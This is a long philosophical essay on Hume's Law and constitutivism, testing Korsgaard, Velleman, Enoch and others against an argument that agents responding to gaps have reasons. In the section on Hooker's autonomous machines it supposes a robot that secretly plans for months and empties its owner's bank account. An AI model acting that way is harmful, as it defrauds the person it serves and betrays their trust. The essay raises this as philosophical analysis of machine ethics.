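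Brown (2015), in *Two Versions of Hume's Law*, finds an ambiguity in the claim that the premises are not moral. It may mean that no premise is moral by itself, or that the premises are not moral when taken together. He compares the premises to the remarks "You are either a genius or an idiot" and "You are no genius". Neither is offensive alone, but anyone who hears both has a right to be annoyed. In the same way, the two premises in the argument against the New Zealanders may each lack moral content but have it together. Brown concludes that Prior refuted the law as a claim about separate premises but not as a claim about the premises together.

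Some logicians would rather reject one of Prior's inferences, because they think premises must be relevant to what they entail. Weiss (2024) defends this approach in *A Relevant Framework for Barriers to Entailment*. But in *A Farewell to Fragility*, Humberstone gives a variant of Prior's argument in which every step is valid in a standard relevance logic, provided that the negation of a non-moral sentence is always non-moral.

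### Changing the norms and nothing else

Prior's trick works just as well against principles outside ethics, such as the widely accepted one that claims about the past never entail claims about the future. "Rome fell" entails "Either Rome fell or it will rain tomorrow." In *Barriers to Entailment* (2023), the philosopher Gillian Russell takes such cases as a sign that the principles need careful restatement, and argues that Hume's Law is as secure as the others.

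In *How to Prove Hume's Law*, Russell changes the norms, leaves everything else alone, and sees which sentences are affected. Her model is made up of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. One counts as the actual world, and at least one, perhaps a different one, as "superb", meaning that everything in it is as it ought to be. "The room ought to be warm" is true in the model if the room is warm in every superb world.

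We can then choose different worlds to count as superb. A sentence is *normative* if, in at least one model, changing that choice can turn the sentence from true to false. "All New Zealanders ought to be shot" is normative, because we can choose a superb world in which they are alive and well. "Tea-drinking is common in England" is not normative, because its truth depends only on what people drink in the actual world.

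According to the theorem, premises that are not normative when taken together do not entail a normative conclusion. The exception is when, whenever the premises are true, the conclusion stays true whichever worlds we count as superb.

Outside the exception, there is a model in which the premises are true and a new choice of superb worlds makes the conclusion false. The premises remain true under the new choice because they are not normative, so they do not entail the conclusion.

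Neither of Prior's arguments is a counterexample to this theorem. When tea-drinking is common in England, the "either-or" sentence is true whatever the norms are, so that argument falls under the exception. When it is not common, the sentence depends entirely on whether New Zealanders ought to be shot, so the premises of the other argument are normative when taken together, much as Brown suggested.

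The exception also covers more interesting cases. Many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can". If they are right, and the woman cannot reach the window, then she has no obligation to shut it. Facts about what an agent is can therefore *remove* an obligation by logic. This is a link between ontology and ethics, though presumably a smaller one than Witkowski and colleagues had in mind.

This method is especially simple to apply to gaps. Any complete description of the woman, her cold room and her disposition to warm it, in words that are not normative, stays true if we make the actual world the only superb one, because that changes only the norms. Everything is then already as it ought to be, so "the room ought to be warm" is false, because the room is cold. The description therefore doesn't entail that the room ought to be warm. The exception doesn't apply, because this choice of superb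 worlds makes the conclusion false. The same argument works for any agent with a real gap to respond to, because its target has not yet come about.

### What the critics add

Russell proved an earlier version of the theorem with the logician Greg Restall. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, pointed out a serious weakness in that version, which did not count "If Jane is a citizen, she ought to vote" as normative. It counted a sentence as normative only if a change in the norms could make it false in *every* model where it was true. But when Jane isn't a citizen, the sentence about her is true whatever the norms are. Russell now requires only one model in which such a change makes the sentence false, so the theorem covers the sentence about Jane.

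Humberstone admires the book but complains that it leaves out conditional obligation. "Citizens ought to vote" may mean that each person who is a citizen has a duty to vote, that it ought to be the case that all citizens vote, or that voting is what ought to happen *given* that someone is a citizen. The missing premise in the five-step argument would probably take the same form, "agents with a target ought to pursue it", and so have the same ambiguity. On one reading, the governor ought to open the shutters, while on another he could comply equally well by giving up his target.

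A naturalist about ethics might go further and object to the method itself, because nobody can change the norms while leaving the facts alone. If being good is some natural property, no possible world contains the same suffering as ours but different duties to relieve it. Russell's models seem to allow such a world. But her theorem needs these models only to determine what follows by logic, which usually doesn't depend on what things are. For example, "the glass contains water" doesn't follow by logic alone from "the glass contains H₂O", even though water is H₂O.

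### Depending on facts without following from them

One fact may hold because of another without following from it logically. Philosophers say that the second fact *grounds* the first. A wine glass is fragile because of how its molecules are bonded, but nobody could deduce that it is fragile from a list of the bonds without a further premise about how such things break. Similarly, the woman may have a duty to leave the window open because the varnish fumes would make her flatmate ill. The facts about his lungs could be all that makes this her duty, even though they don't logically entail it.

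Pigden (2025), in his review *Barriers to Entailment*, defends the theorem against some philosophers' worry that if moral facts depend on natural ones, a full statement of the natural facts must entail the moral ones, which would make Hume's Law false. He replies that the connecting claim, "if the natural facts are like this, then she ought to do that", may be true and even necessary, but it isn't a truth of *logic*. He also denies that the theorem supports a deep divide between facts and values. Claims about the future don't follow from claims about the past either, but nobody concludes that they can't be true.

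The theorem therefore implies that if the first three steps of the five-step argument describe agents only by their dispositions and representations, the authoritative reason in the fourth does not follow by logic alone. The argument could avoid this by putting authoritative reasons into the first step, but that step would then be false of the governor.

The theorem does not rule out a connecting premise that is true by definition, though Godwin's example makes one look unlikely. An ascetic may know what it is to want a warm room and still think that such wants give nobody any reason to act. The theorem also leaves open whether an agent's targets or welfare might ground reasons, or whether some reasons are natural facts. But anyone who takes one of these routes has to say which facts provide the reasons. In the prison, the obvious candidate is the prisoner's shivering. It gives the governor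 a reason to close the shutters, and the gap he is actually responding to is not part of that reason.

Witkowski and colleagues can also answer that they called the agent's response to a mismatch *evidence* of a link between ontology and ethics, and evidence need not entail what it supports. The sun has risen every day so far, which is an excellent reason to expect it to rise tomorrow but doesn't entail that it will. Their observation would support the link if it were more likely with the link than without it. That is hard to believe of the observation by itself, because hungry foxes would still hunt even if hunger gave them no authoritative reason to do anything, since foxes that didn't would have left fewer cubs.

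## Korsgaard and Velleman on the aims of action

Constitutivists look for the argument's missing premise in standards that apply to a thing because of the kind of thing it is. Their usual example is a house.

A house whose roof lets in the rain is a defective house. We can infer the defect from the leak without the extra premise that houses ought to keep out the rain, because a house belongs to a *functional kind*, a kind defined by what its members are for. The inference relies on the meaning of "house", so it does not threaten Hume's Law. But it is harder to reject than Searle's derivation. Godwin understood promises and still denied that they bind anyone, whereas someone who saw nothing wrong with a house that gave no shelter would not know what houses are.

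A blunt guillotine is defective, but it doesn't follow that anybody ought to sharpen it. Even the requirement that a house keep out the rain matters to a builder only while she is building a house. It no longer applies if she decides to make a garden sculpture instead.

Constitutivists think agency is different because nobody can decide to stop being an agent. In *Self-Constitution*, the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard (2009) points out that "choosing not to act makes not acting a kind of action". So if agency has standards of its own, they should apply to everyone who makes choices.

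### Acting as a whole

Suppose the woman at her desk is cold but wants to finish her paragraph before she gets up. On one picture of the mind, reason and passion struggle inside her, and the winner determines what she does. Korsgaard (2008), in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, calls this the "Combat Model" and attributes it to Hume. She prefers a "Constitutional Model", in which reason and passion have different jobs, like the offices of a state.

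The critical notice *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* illustrates the comparison with the example of a demand that Iran stop developing nuclear technology. A Canadian commentator who makes the demand speaks only for himself, but the foreign minister speaks for Canada, because the constitution gives the minister that role. Similarly, a desire that moves the woman without her agreement is only a force at work in her, but when she reflects on it and endorses it, the action is hers.

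Korsgaard's argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. A reflective agent can step back from her impulses, so she has to decide which of them to act on.
2. What she does is her action only if it comes from her as a whole, and not from an impulse that has overpowered the others.
3. It comes from her as a whole only if she chooses by a principle that she regards as her own.
4. So anyone who acts is trying to follow the principles that make this kind of choice possible, which are Kant's hypothetical and categorical imperatives.

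Korsgaard holds that to act is to make yourself the cause of some end. To be a *cause*, you must use means that work, as the hypothetical imperative requires. For *you* to be the cause, you must also follow the categorical imperative, which tells you to act only on maxims that you can will as universal laws. A maxim states an act together with its purpose, such as "I will shut the window to get warm".

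In *How We Can Be Free*, Korsgaard (2024) gives a reason to doubt that the hypothetical imperative is the missing premise, even though it seems to require every agent to pursue its target. She argues that merely wanting an end gives nobody a reason to take the means. An agent must *will* the end, and an agent with no reason to will it has no reason to take the means either. She adds that both the end and the means must be morally permissible. The prison governor's wish for a freezing cell therefore gives him no reason to open the shutters. Korsgaard would presumably reject the fourth step of the 2023 argument as it stands, because a target has no authority just by being a target. She offers instead an account of how agents have to choose their targets.

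### Willing just this once

Korsgaard's third step requires a principle, and she thinks a principle has to be general. She defends this by arguing against "particularistic willing", acting for a reason that applies to one case and implies nothing about any other.

Suppose the woman shuts the window because she is cold, but has no view about what she should do if she is cold tomorrow in the same circumstances. Korsgaard thinks that nothing would separate the woman from whichever impulse she was acting on, and that over time she would be "a mere heap" of impulses. If the woman replies, "I am the one who acts on *that* impulse," but can't say what type of impulse it is, she can only mean the impulse she is acting on now, and her remark is empty.

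Korsgaard asks for only modest generality. Her universal laws are "provisional", so the woman may revise her maxim when she meets a case she had not foreseen, such as one involving a tin of varnish and a flatmate with asthma.

*Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* replies with a case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A mother decides that she has most reason to give up her child for adoption, but when the time comes, she can't sign the papers. She hasn't changed her mind about the reasons. Nor does she think that other mothers should keep their children, or that she would keep another child of her own. She wants to act on her desire to keep *this* child, much as the child may want one particular blanket and refuse an identical one. Yet her decision to keep the child seems to express who she is.

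Korsgaard might say that the mother has not reflected enough, because she could still step back from her desire and ask whether to endorse it. But the mother could step back from a principle in the same way. Korsgaard has suggested elsewhere that this questioning ends when it reaches principles that are constitutive of rational activity. According to the critical notice, the argument against particularistic willing was supposed to prove that such principles exist, so Korsgaard can't assume them in making it.

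Keeping the child will presumably shape what the mother does for the next twenty years, which gives her a continuity that a heap of impulses lacks. So Korsgaard may be right that an agent needs some continuity. But hers comes from her attachment to one person, and a universal law about mothers seems to add nothing to it.

The categorical imperative in this sense rules out very little. The governor can easily will that whenever he has charge of such a prisoner, he will keep him cold. Korsgaard accepts that even "I shall do whatever I am inclined to do" is a universal principle. She therefore distinguishes the categorical imperative from the *moral law*, which requires us to act only on maxims that all rational beings could act on together in a workable cooperative system.

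### From my reasons to yours

Getting to the moral law requires a step much like the fifth in the 2023 argument, in which one agent's reasons come to have force for another. Korsgaard illustrates the difficulty with two people who want the same object, each of whom thinks he has a reason to shoot the other for it. If reasons are *private*, each can universalise his own by admitting that the other has a reason to shoot him too, and they are still at war even though they understand each other perfectly. To avoid this, reasons must be *public*, so that one person's reasons can have force for another.

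Korsgaard argues that we need public reasons even to remain unified agents over time. Her main example is Derek Parfit's Russian nobleman, a young socialist who expects to inherit a great estate and plans to give the land to the peasants. Because he fears he will have become more conservative by then, he signs a contract that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he begs her to. Korsgaard thinks he is in a state of civil war, because he treats the reasons he will have later as obstacles and gives them no weight. In her view, an agent who is to be one person at twenty-five and at sixty must share reasons with his later self, as separate people share reasons.

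Doctor and colleagues also compare an agent's future self with another person, but they do it by denying that there is a lasting self. Korsgaard thinks there can be a lasting agent, provided we do the work of making one.

The critical notice changes the example slightly, so that the nobleman thinks every nobleman has a duty to look after *his own* serfs. This is a private reason, since it gives nobody else a reason to help those serfs, but it applies to the nobleman at sixty as much as at twenty-five. He therefore doesn't need to treat any reason as public to condemn his older self for keeping the land. The notice also points out that even a very good person might learn that she was about to suffer a moral collapse, and would then have every reason to plot against her future self.

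Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, finds a further gap between making a reason public and having others share it. A man can explain that he took the last seat on the train because he was tired. The other passengers will understand his reason, but they need not think it gives them any reason to stand.

Pauer-Studer would ground morality in a social practice instead. A basketball player who commits a foul is still playing basketball, but one who rejects the rules altogether is not. Similarly, a person can remain a moral agent after breaking moral rules, but not after rejecting them all. She thinks people have reason to join the practice because otherwise they would be subject to one another's arbitrary wills. This is an attractive account of morality, but it makes moral norms constitutive only of *moral* agency. The link to ethics then depends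 on people's need to live together on terms of respect, rather than on agency alone.

### How can anyone act badly?

If an action has to meet certain standards to be an action at all, it seems that nobody can perform a bad one. Korsgaard answers by comparing actions to houses. A house with a leaking roof is still a house, and it becomes a pile of bricks only when too much is missing. Similarly, a bad action is still an action, but a defective one that does a poor job of making its agent a unified whole.

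This reply requires that unity come in degrees, but the argument against particularistic willing assumed that a person either has a principle or is a heap. *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* notes that Korsgaard quietly moves from *having* an inner constitution to having a *good* one. Following Plato's *Republic*, she describes souls ruled by honour, by prudence, by whatever they happen to want, or by a single obsession. All of these souls have a principle, but she thinks none is fully unified.

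Korsgaard's example of a person ruled by whatever he wants is Jeremy, a student who sits down one evening to study for an exam. He feels restless and goes for a walk. A book in a shop window draws him inside, but before he finds it he meets his friend Neil, who invites him for a beer. The noise of the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home before the beer arrives, in too much pain to study. He has not studied, looked at the book or drunk the beer, and has hardly had a walk.

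Korsgaard thinks Jeremy's impulses defeat each other and leave him almost incapable of effective action. The critical notice replies that Jeremy follows his principle all evening, since he always does what he most wants. It then describes a better man who has an identical evening. For him, the book is a rare edition he has long wanted to give his father, and Neil is the man he loves. At each point he thinks about what matters most and makes a sensible choice, yet he also gets nothing done. The tyrant pursues power without distraction, yet Korsgaard ranks him below Jeremy.

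"Unity" must therefore mean something other than single-mindedness or getting things done, and it isn't clear what. The architect Frank Gehry designed his own house in Santa Monica so that its parts would clash. Every house needs some kind of unity, but that doesn't make Gehry's defective. Likewise, every agent may need enough unity to make a choice without needing the kind that only a just person has.

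The governor is also a problem for Korsgaard. As Pauer-Studer observes, people often pursue evil ends with careful reflection and planning, and they may be thoroughly unified agents. She also poses a dilemma. If autonomy consists in following the categorical imperative, then nobody can autonomously choose an evil law. If people can autonomously choose an evil law, then autonomy alone doesn't commit them to morality, so Korsgaard can't derive morality from it. Rose-Barry (2017), in *Defective Actions and Tyrannical Souls*, likewise argues that Korsgaard can't adequately account for evil.

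A defender could say that the standards describe a capacity, not every use of it. Fix (2026), in *Exceptional Exercises of Constitutive Capacities*, takes this approach to two other claims about action, one of which is that people act under the guise of the good. He argues that apparent counterexamples are possible but unusual exercises of the capacity. Similarly, someone who stumbles is still using her ability to walk. But we know what walking well looks like, and it is much harder to say which exercises of agency are normal.

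### Jeremy and the evidence

Some readers will recognise Jeremy's evening. A person with ADHD, which affects attention and impulse control, may have many like it, and may have heard since childhood that such evenings are a failing.

In *Disability and Nature-First Constitutivism*, Paakkunainen (2026) uses ADHD to question how we know what good agency is. She targets views on which the nature of human agency sets the standards of excellence and defect for human agents. She argues that common negative assumptions about disability distort our judgements about that nature and lead us to overlook a hypothesis worth considering, that some disabled ways of being an agent are compatible with excellence.

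This makes Jeremy's case weak evidence, but it doesn't show that agency has no standards, since people can be wrong about standards that exist. Philosophers who immediately see his evening as defective may be drawing on a familiar picture of the good student rather than an insight into action itself. Paakkunainen thinks we may be able to avoid such distortions, but only by seriously examining both the assumptions and the disabled ways of acting.

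The difficulty is worse for an ethics as broad as the one Witkowski and colleagues propose. If we misjudge other humans because they organise their days differently, we will probably also misjudge creatures whose lives aren't divided into days. Paakkunainen also suggests that there may be more than one form of agency. If these forms had different standards, the nature of agency would not yield a single set of norms for everyone.

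### A machine that cannot do wrong

Korsgaard tries to allow for bad actions, but Hooker accepts in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018; also in a version written with Tae Wan Kim) that there are none. He defines an action as behaviour that can be explained both by physical causes and by reasons the agent could give. A mosquito's bite or a hiccup can be explained only by physical causes, whereas holding one's breath to stop the hiccups can be explained in both ways.

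A robot could be an agent by this definition. Hooker imagines a household robot that leaves the dishes unwashed. When its owner asks why, the robot explains that its joints are rusting and that its mechanic advised it to avoid water until it had a protective coating. If the owner can routinely have such conversations with the robot, he can reasonably treat it as an agent, even if he could also predict everything it does from its program.

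Hooker derives ethics from agency using a principle like Korsgaard's. If I take a reason to justify my action, I must accept that it justifies the same action for everyone to whom it applies. Suppose I lie because it is convenient to deceive someone. If everyone lied whenever deception was convenient, nobody would believe the lies, and lying would no longer serve my purpose. Hooker concludes that my reasoning contradicts itself, so it can't explain what I did, and my lie was mere behaviour. A truly autonomous machine would therefore have to be ethical. Hooker and Kim say that ethics places internal constraints on autonomous action.

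The principle is less rigid than it may sound. It allows someone to lie to protect a refugee, because the lie is meant to keep the authorities from learning where the refugee is, and it would still do that if everybody in such a position lied and the authorities believed nobody. The principle also affects how we may treat wrongdoers. A mugger is not exercising agency, so grabbing his arm does not violate his autonomy. Tying up a tax cheat, however, would violate his autonomy, because it would stop him from doing many innocent things.

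The weak point is the claim that bad reasons can't explain behaviour. "He lied because it was convenient" is a good explanation, and detectives rely on explanations like it. The liar's policy may fail if everyone adopts it, but he knows that not everyone will. By Hooker's test, the liar's reasons need only be coherent enough to explain what he did, and they seem to be.

Hooker can insist on his definition, but it then offers little reassurance about machines. If a robot emptied its owner's bank account after months of clever planning, it would not help the owner to learn that the robot had not, strictly speaking, acted. Hooker admits that building such machines would be risky and that some would be "clever scoundrels". He thinks designers would have to build in ethical scruples, perhaps by training a machine to give reasons for its output and then test those reasons. If so, not every intelligent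 agent already has the link between agency and ethics.

### Making sense to oneself

David Velleman, who denied that desires are value judgements, has a less demanding account of what action aims at. He compares action with belief. Belief aims at truth, which is why evidence counts as a reason to believe something. Velleman thinks action also has an aim, which is to make sense to oneself, and that this aim determines what counts as a reason to act.

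In *Practical Reflection* (1989), Velleman describes someone walking up Fifth Avenue who suddenly realises that he doesn't know what he is doing. He can see where he is walking but can't remember why, so he stops to think. There is a gap between what he is doing and what he can understand himself as doing. He can close it by remembering that he was on his way home, or by doing something else he understands.

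We seldom have to stop like this, because our wish to understand ourselves usually guides us in advance. We tend to do what we already expect to do, as long as it fits what we know of our wants, habits and circumstances. On Velleman's view, an intention is a kind of self-fulfilling expectation. A reason for an action is then something that would make it intelligible to the person doing it. Given the cold, it makes sense to the woman to shut the window, but not to stand on her head.

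This aim can favor one way of closing a gap over another, which the idea of a gap alone cannot. A gap can close from either side, as Sue's did when she stopped wanting the 49ers to win. Velleman can say that a person has more reason to close it in whichever way makes better sense of her as a whole. If Sue has followed the team for thirty years, she may find it harder to understand dropping the team at half-time than staying miserable until the end.

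An obvious objection is that cruelty can make sense to the person who acts. The governor thinks of himself as a hard man, so he would expect himself to open the shutters, while a sudden act of mercy might bewilder him. Velleman does not claim that every agent has a reason to be moral on every occasion. In *How We Get Along* (2009), he compares people to actors who improvise together, each playing himself. Each has to make sense to the others and make sense of them, which gives them reason to settle on ways of behaving that everybody can follow. For example, a man who pushes to the front of a queue makes it hard for those behind him to go on queueing.

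Velleman therefore claims only that practical reasoning favours morality over time, without guaranteeing it, and he calls his view "kinda Kantian". He is wise to be modest, because although shared understanding does seem to encourage some predictability and fair dealing, it may also exist in an unjust society. In a strict caste society, everyone may know exactly who should kneel to whom, and people may understand each other more easily than the citizens of a free country do. We would need some standard besides intelligibility to criticise that society.

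Paul Katsafanas, in *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics* (2013), draws two constitutive aims from Nietzsche. One is to act in a way that the agent approves of and would still approve of if she knew more about her motives. For example, a father may believe that he is disinheriting his daughter on principle. If he would stop approving once he learned that he was doing it out of spite, he has failed by this standard. The other is a version of the will to power, which Katsafanas understands as seeking and overcoming resistance. A woman doing a crossword wants to work out the answers, so she would be annoyed if somebody filled it in for her, even though that would close the gap between the empty grid and the full one.

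These aims give people some reason to reject values that condemn all struggle. But a safe-breaker also enjoys struggling with a difficult safe, and he may approve of himself even if he fully understands his motives.

### More guidance, fewer agents

Each of these philosophers tells us more about how to act than we could learn from the observation that agents respond to gaps. A torpedo that hits its target has closed its gap, and there is no further standard for it to meet. But a person who gets what she was after may still have acted on an impulse she doesn't endorse, or have no idea why she did it, or be disappointed that it was so easy. It makes sense to call these failures *as an agent*, which supports the third step of the 2023 argument for reflective adults.

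But the support doesn't extend to every intelligent agent. A bacterium can't ask whether to act on its attraction to galactose, and a thermostat is never puzzled by what it is doing. Korsgaard does try to include other animals. As Kohler (2021) explains, she thinks they share the purpose of constituting themselves but need not be aware of it, while rational beings choose the principles that guide them. A fox can therefore be an agent on her view, but it chooses no maxims and so can't test them against the categorical imperative. A defender could widen the aims until they fit the fox and the thermostat, perhaps by counting any stable behaviour as "making sense", but aims that broad would give the woman at her desk no guidance.

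A critic may say that, even for reflective adults, constitutive standards have only *conceptual* force, meaning that they determine only what we call things. If I keep moving my pawns sideways, I am no longer playing chess, but it doesn't follow that I ought to move them forwards. Similarly, if a man's behaviour falls short of the standards of action, perhaps we should stop calling it action.

Stefano Bertea, a philosopher of law, replies that the two roles are compatible. He argues that standards of agency apply to us because of the kind of creatures we are, which is a conceptual matter, and that they also guide our practical lives. He is right that one standard can play both roles. The rules of English grammar, for example, help to define the language, and they also give a foreigner who wants to be understood a reason to correct her sentences.

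Her reason, however, comes partly from wanting people to understand her. If she chose to speak French, the rules of English would give her no reason to do anything. Bertea can answer that nobody can opt out of agency in this way, but being unable to leave a practice is not obviously a reason to do well at it. David Enoch made this the central objection to constitutivism by asking why anyone should care about being an agent.

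## Enoch's objection: why be an agent?

Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, imagines someone who accepts everything Korsgaard claims about agency, including that nobody counts as an agent without trying to constitute himself as a unified whole. But this person doesn't see why he should be an agent, and declares, "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent." A shmagent is very like an agent but lacks this one aim, and it performs "shmactions", which are very like actions, instead of actions.

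Enoch compares agency to chess. A chess player tries to checkmate her opponent, so if moving her rook would do that, it is the correct move. But Silverstein (2015) points out in *The Shmagency Question* that if the building is about to collapse, she should get out instead. The rules and aim of chess determine which moves are good chess, but she has reason to make those moves only if she has reason to play, and the rules don't give her that reason. If agency is like chess, its aim gives reasons only to those who have a reason to be agents. That reason would have to come from somewhere other than the nature of agency, so constitutivists would not have explained where all reasons come from.

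The objection doesn't depend on what the aim is. Ferrero (2009) shows in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* how it can be repeated. Suppose someone compares agency with shmagency from a standpoint that includes both, which he calls "uberagency". We could then ask why anyone should be an uberagent, and so on for ever. If Enoch is right, a standard doesn't bind people unconditionally just because it is part of an activity. This would apply to responding to gaps, so the fourth step of the 2023 argument could not rest only on the claim that every agent responds to them.

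### Asking from the inside

Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. It has the largest "jurisdiction" of any enterprise, because anyone who plays chess, joins a church or gives up either is acting intentionally. It is also closed under reflection. Someone who wonders whether to go on being an agent is exercising her agency by weighing reasons, so she can't suspend it while she decides. A chess player, by contrast, can consider whether chess is worth her time without playing chess.

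People do stop being agents, sometimes deliberately, as when they take a sleeping pill. Ferrero argues that someone deciding whether to take the pill is still looking for a good enough reason, so she is still reasoning by the standards of agency. The shmagent claims to be indifferent to those standards, but he argues and demands reasons, and Ferrero takes this to show that he is an agent.

Enoch (2011), in *Shmagency revisited*, grants that people can't avoid being agents but doesn't see how this helps. The fact that people do something doesn't show that they should, and he thinks the fact that they can't avoid doing it doesn't show this either. His example is a reluctant patriot, who thinks patriotism is unjustified but is still moved by the flag, the anthem and his country's tennis team. The patriot has tried to stop caring and can't, but he can still sensibly ask whether he *should* care,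 and he is fairly confident that he shouldn't. Paakkunainen gives another example, in which someone makes up a game of stealing food from children and then can't stop playing it. Being unable to stop doesn't seem to give him any reason to take the food.

Enoch also objects that Ferrero treats the sceptic as an opponent to catch in a contradiction. Suppose a philosopher publishes a paper arguing that philosophers should write books instead of papers, because writing papers corrupts the mind. She may be a hypocrite, but if her argument is good, everyone else who writes papers still has to answer it. Likewise, Enoch thinks we need to explain why the standards of agency matter even if no shmagent could consistently ask us to.

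Ferrero replied in 2018 by distinguishing an external challenge, in which someone outside agency asks for a reason to join, from an internal one, in which an agent asks whether she has reason to remain one. Leffler explains in *New Shmagency Worries* (2019) that Ferrero uses inescapability only against the external challenge. He doesn't claim that it shows agency to be worthwhile, and he leaves the internal question open. He also rejects the idea that an aim gains authority because people can't help being moved by it, since they may experience such an aim as a compulsion. His reply relies only on the claim that nobody can ask for reasons without exercising agency.

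### The governor hesitates

The being that matters most for the 2023 argument has the relevant aim. Suppose the prison governor finds that the cell has warmed to 18 degrees again. He registers the gap and feels the usual urge to open the shutters, but with his hand on the latch he asks himself whether he should. His question is ordinary and internal, and he is not a shmagent, because he has the aim and is already acting on it.

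Ferrero's reply also applies fairly well to gap-responding. The governor lacks an answer he wants, which is itself a gap, and he is trying to close it by thinking. A being that responded to no gaps would probably never ask whether it should. In one respect, gap-responding is even harder to escape than intentional agency, because people keep doing it in their sleep, as when someone who is cold pulls up the blanket without waking.

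But none of this helps the governor decide. He can close the gap by opening the shutters or, as Sue did with the 49ers, by losing the desire. If he goes to supper instead, he is responding to his hunger. He responds to some gap whatever he does, so the fact that he can't avoid responding doesn't favour any option. Under Korsgaard's standard he would at least have to test his maxim, though the maxim would pass.

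Leffler suggests a useful test. A reason has normative force only if an agent can't legitimately ignore it just because he wants something else. The governor's gap gives him no such reason, because it disappears once he wants a warm cell instead of a cold one. But the prisoner's shivering continues whatever the governor wants.

### What a reason is

Silverstein thinks constitutivists should stop relying on inescapability, because agency is easy to escape. He can leave his office only by doing something in it, such as moving his chair towards the door, but that doesn't make the office inescapable. Similarly, people may have to act in order to stop being agents, but they still stop every night when they fall asleep.

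He also sees no problem if the aim of agency sometimes favours giving up agency. Suppose all action aimed at pleasure and this made pleasure the standard for judging actions. People who pursue pleasure too eagerly often fail to get it, so by this standard they might do better to stop deliberating for a while. That wouldn't undermine the standard, since they would be stopping for the sake of pleasure.

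Silverstein thinks the standard gets its authority from what a reason *is*. Nobody needs a reason to count H₂O as water, because water is H₂O. Similarly, a reason for action may simply be something that stands in the right relation to agency's constitutive aim. If so, constitutivists don't need a further norm requiring agents to pursue that aim. As Silverstein notes, Enoch allows that such an explanation may be possible.

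On this view, the shmagent has no reasons, because only beings that can act on the basis of reasoning have reasons to act. Enoch can't give him reasons by inventing the word "shmaction", just as nobody could give rocks reasons by saying that they perform "ractions".

Having reasons may not require being able to reason. Silverstein thinks it would be ludicrous to say that a sleeping person has a reason to wake up, but the claim sounds much less ludicrous if her bedroom is on fire. He could reply that waking would be good for her and that her neighbours have a reason to wake her, and that this may be all we mean when we say she has a reason to wake up.

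If Silverstein is right, however, the fourth step of the 2023 argument fails for many of the agents it is meant to cover. In his example, squirrels do many things but have no reasons for doing them. Yet a squirrel that restocks its empty store in October seems to be responding to a gap. If it is, responding to gaps would not be enough for having reasons, and the bacterium would have none either.

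A defender could drop Silverstein's restriction and hold that a reason just is whatever helps to close a gap. It would then make no sense to ask why closing gaps matters. But the governor would also have a reason to open the shutters, and the torpedo would have a reason to turn towards the ship. An account of what reasons are should fit the cases we are already confident about, and we are confident that governors and torpedoes don't have reasons.

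Paakkunainen's simpler defense of constitutivism is that shmagents *can* ask for a reason to be agents, but constitutivists don't need to supply one. Suppose a hundred objects are red because of how their surfaces reflect light. There doesn't have to be another red object that makes them red. Similarly, if the standards of agency make certain facts count as reasons, there doesn't have to be another reason to obey those standards. A reason to be an agent wouldn't help anyway. If it didn't come from agency, constitutivists wouldn't have explained every reason, and if it did, they would have to explain it the same way as the others.

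This seems right, and it protects the 2023 argument as well as Korsgaard's. Witkowski and colleagues don't need to find a reason to be a creature that responds to gaps. But Paakkunainen accepts that she has only removed an obstacle. Anyone who thinks agency differs from chess still has to explain how its standards give rise to reasons, and the observation about mismatches doesn't explain this.

### A pill for the mother

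Even if constitutivists could explain how agency gives people reasons, these might be the wrong reasons. Tenenbaum (2019), in *Formalism and constitutivism in Kantian practical philosophy*, thinks that appeals to inescapability answer some versions of Enoch's objection but leave constitutivism open to the worry that it alienates us from the moral norms it claims we must follow. He traces the worry to the relation between the norms of agency and the particular ends that agents pursue. For example, a man visits a friend in hospital because he wants the friend to be less lonely. If a philosopher tells him that his reason for going is to make himself a unified agent, he may accept that the visit has this effect but feel that the explanation leaves out his friend.

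The problem is worse if the aim is to close gaps. The mother who runs back into the burning house wants to get her child out. Suppose a neighbour offers her a pill that would instantly stop her caring about the child. If her reason for going in were to close the gap, she should take the pill, which would close it faster and with less danger to her. She would rightly be horrified by the offer, because her reason is that the child is in danger.

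Tenenbaum's solution is a "formalist" interpretation of Kant. Roughly, on this view, the basic norms of practical reason concern the form of pursuing any end and don't add an end of their own. By analogy, someone who believes that it is raining usually isn't *aiming* at consistency, but he would still be making a mistake if he also believed that it was dry.

A defender of the 2023 argument could similarly say that wanting the child safe just is being disposed to get her from danger to safety, and that closing the gap is not a separate goal. The pill would then do nothing to achieve what the mother wants. But the governor's wish for a cold cell has the same form, so this form can't be what gives the mother her reason.

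### Too thin or too easy to escape

The philosopher Evan Tiffany accepts that nobody can coherently challenge agency from outside it, but he argues that constitutivists use "agency" in two senses. When they argue that nobody can escape it, they mean something minimal, such as being able to act for reasons. When they derive norms from it, they mean something much richer, such as Korsgaard's conception, on which an agent is committed to the categorical imperative. Tiffany insists that they use one sense throughout, but minimal agency is too thin to give us substantial norms, and we can escape the richer kind. A shmagent can therefore admit to being an agent in the minimal sense and still ask why he should be one in the richer sense.

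Leffler thinks Tiffany begs the question. Constitutivists can deny that any thin kind of agency matters here. They can say that anyone who acts intentionally is already committed to everything agency involves, and that animal agency is too different to bring the same commitments. If they are right, people can't be agents in the thin sense without also being agents in the rich one.

Walden (2018), in *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency*, adds that finding an equivocation in one constitutivist's argument doesn't show that a better argument is impossible. Elijah Millgram has offered more general grounds for doubt. He thinks "action" may be like "game", a word for many activities that have no single feature in common. He also compares theories of action with styles of computer programming, which programmers invented to solve problems. It would be silly to argue about which style all programs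 must have by nature. If ways of organising action are also inventions, we should ask which ones are useful to build.

Walden isn't convinced that past failures show agency has no single nature. He suggests that agency, like art, is "an essentially contested kind", and thinks this undermines traditional constitutivism but leaves room for a new version. Millgram's comparison still fits gap-responding quite well. Checking the present state against a target is a very useful way to control behaviour, but Braitenberg's vehicles work without it.

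Leffler rejects Tiffany's argument but raises two new worries. He describes "sophisticated" shmagents, who are intelligent, seem to deliberate, prefer some options to others, and can explain their actions. They lack only the feature that constitutivists use to explain reasons. For instance, his Martians are moved by desires and beliefs in the way Hume's followers describe, so they need not be committed to the categorical imperative. If a Martian asks why she should care about it, it is hard to see how her asking is self-defeating.

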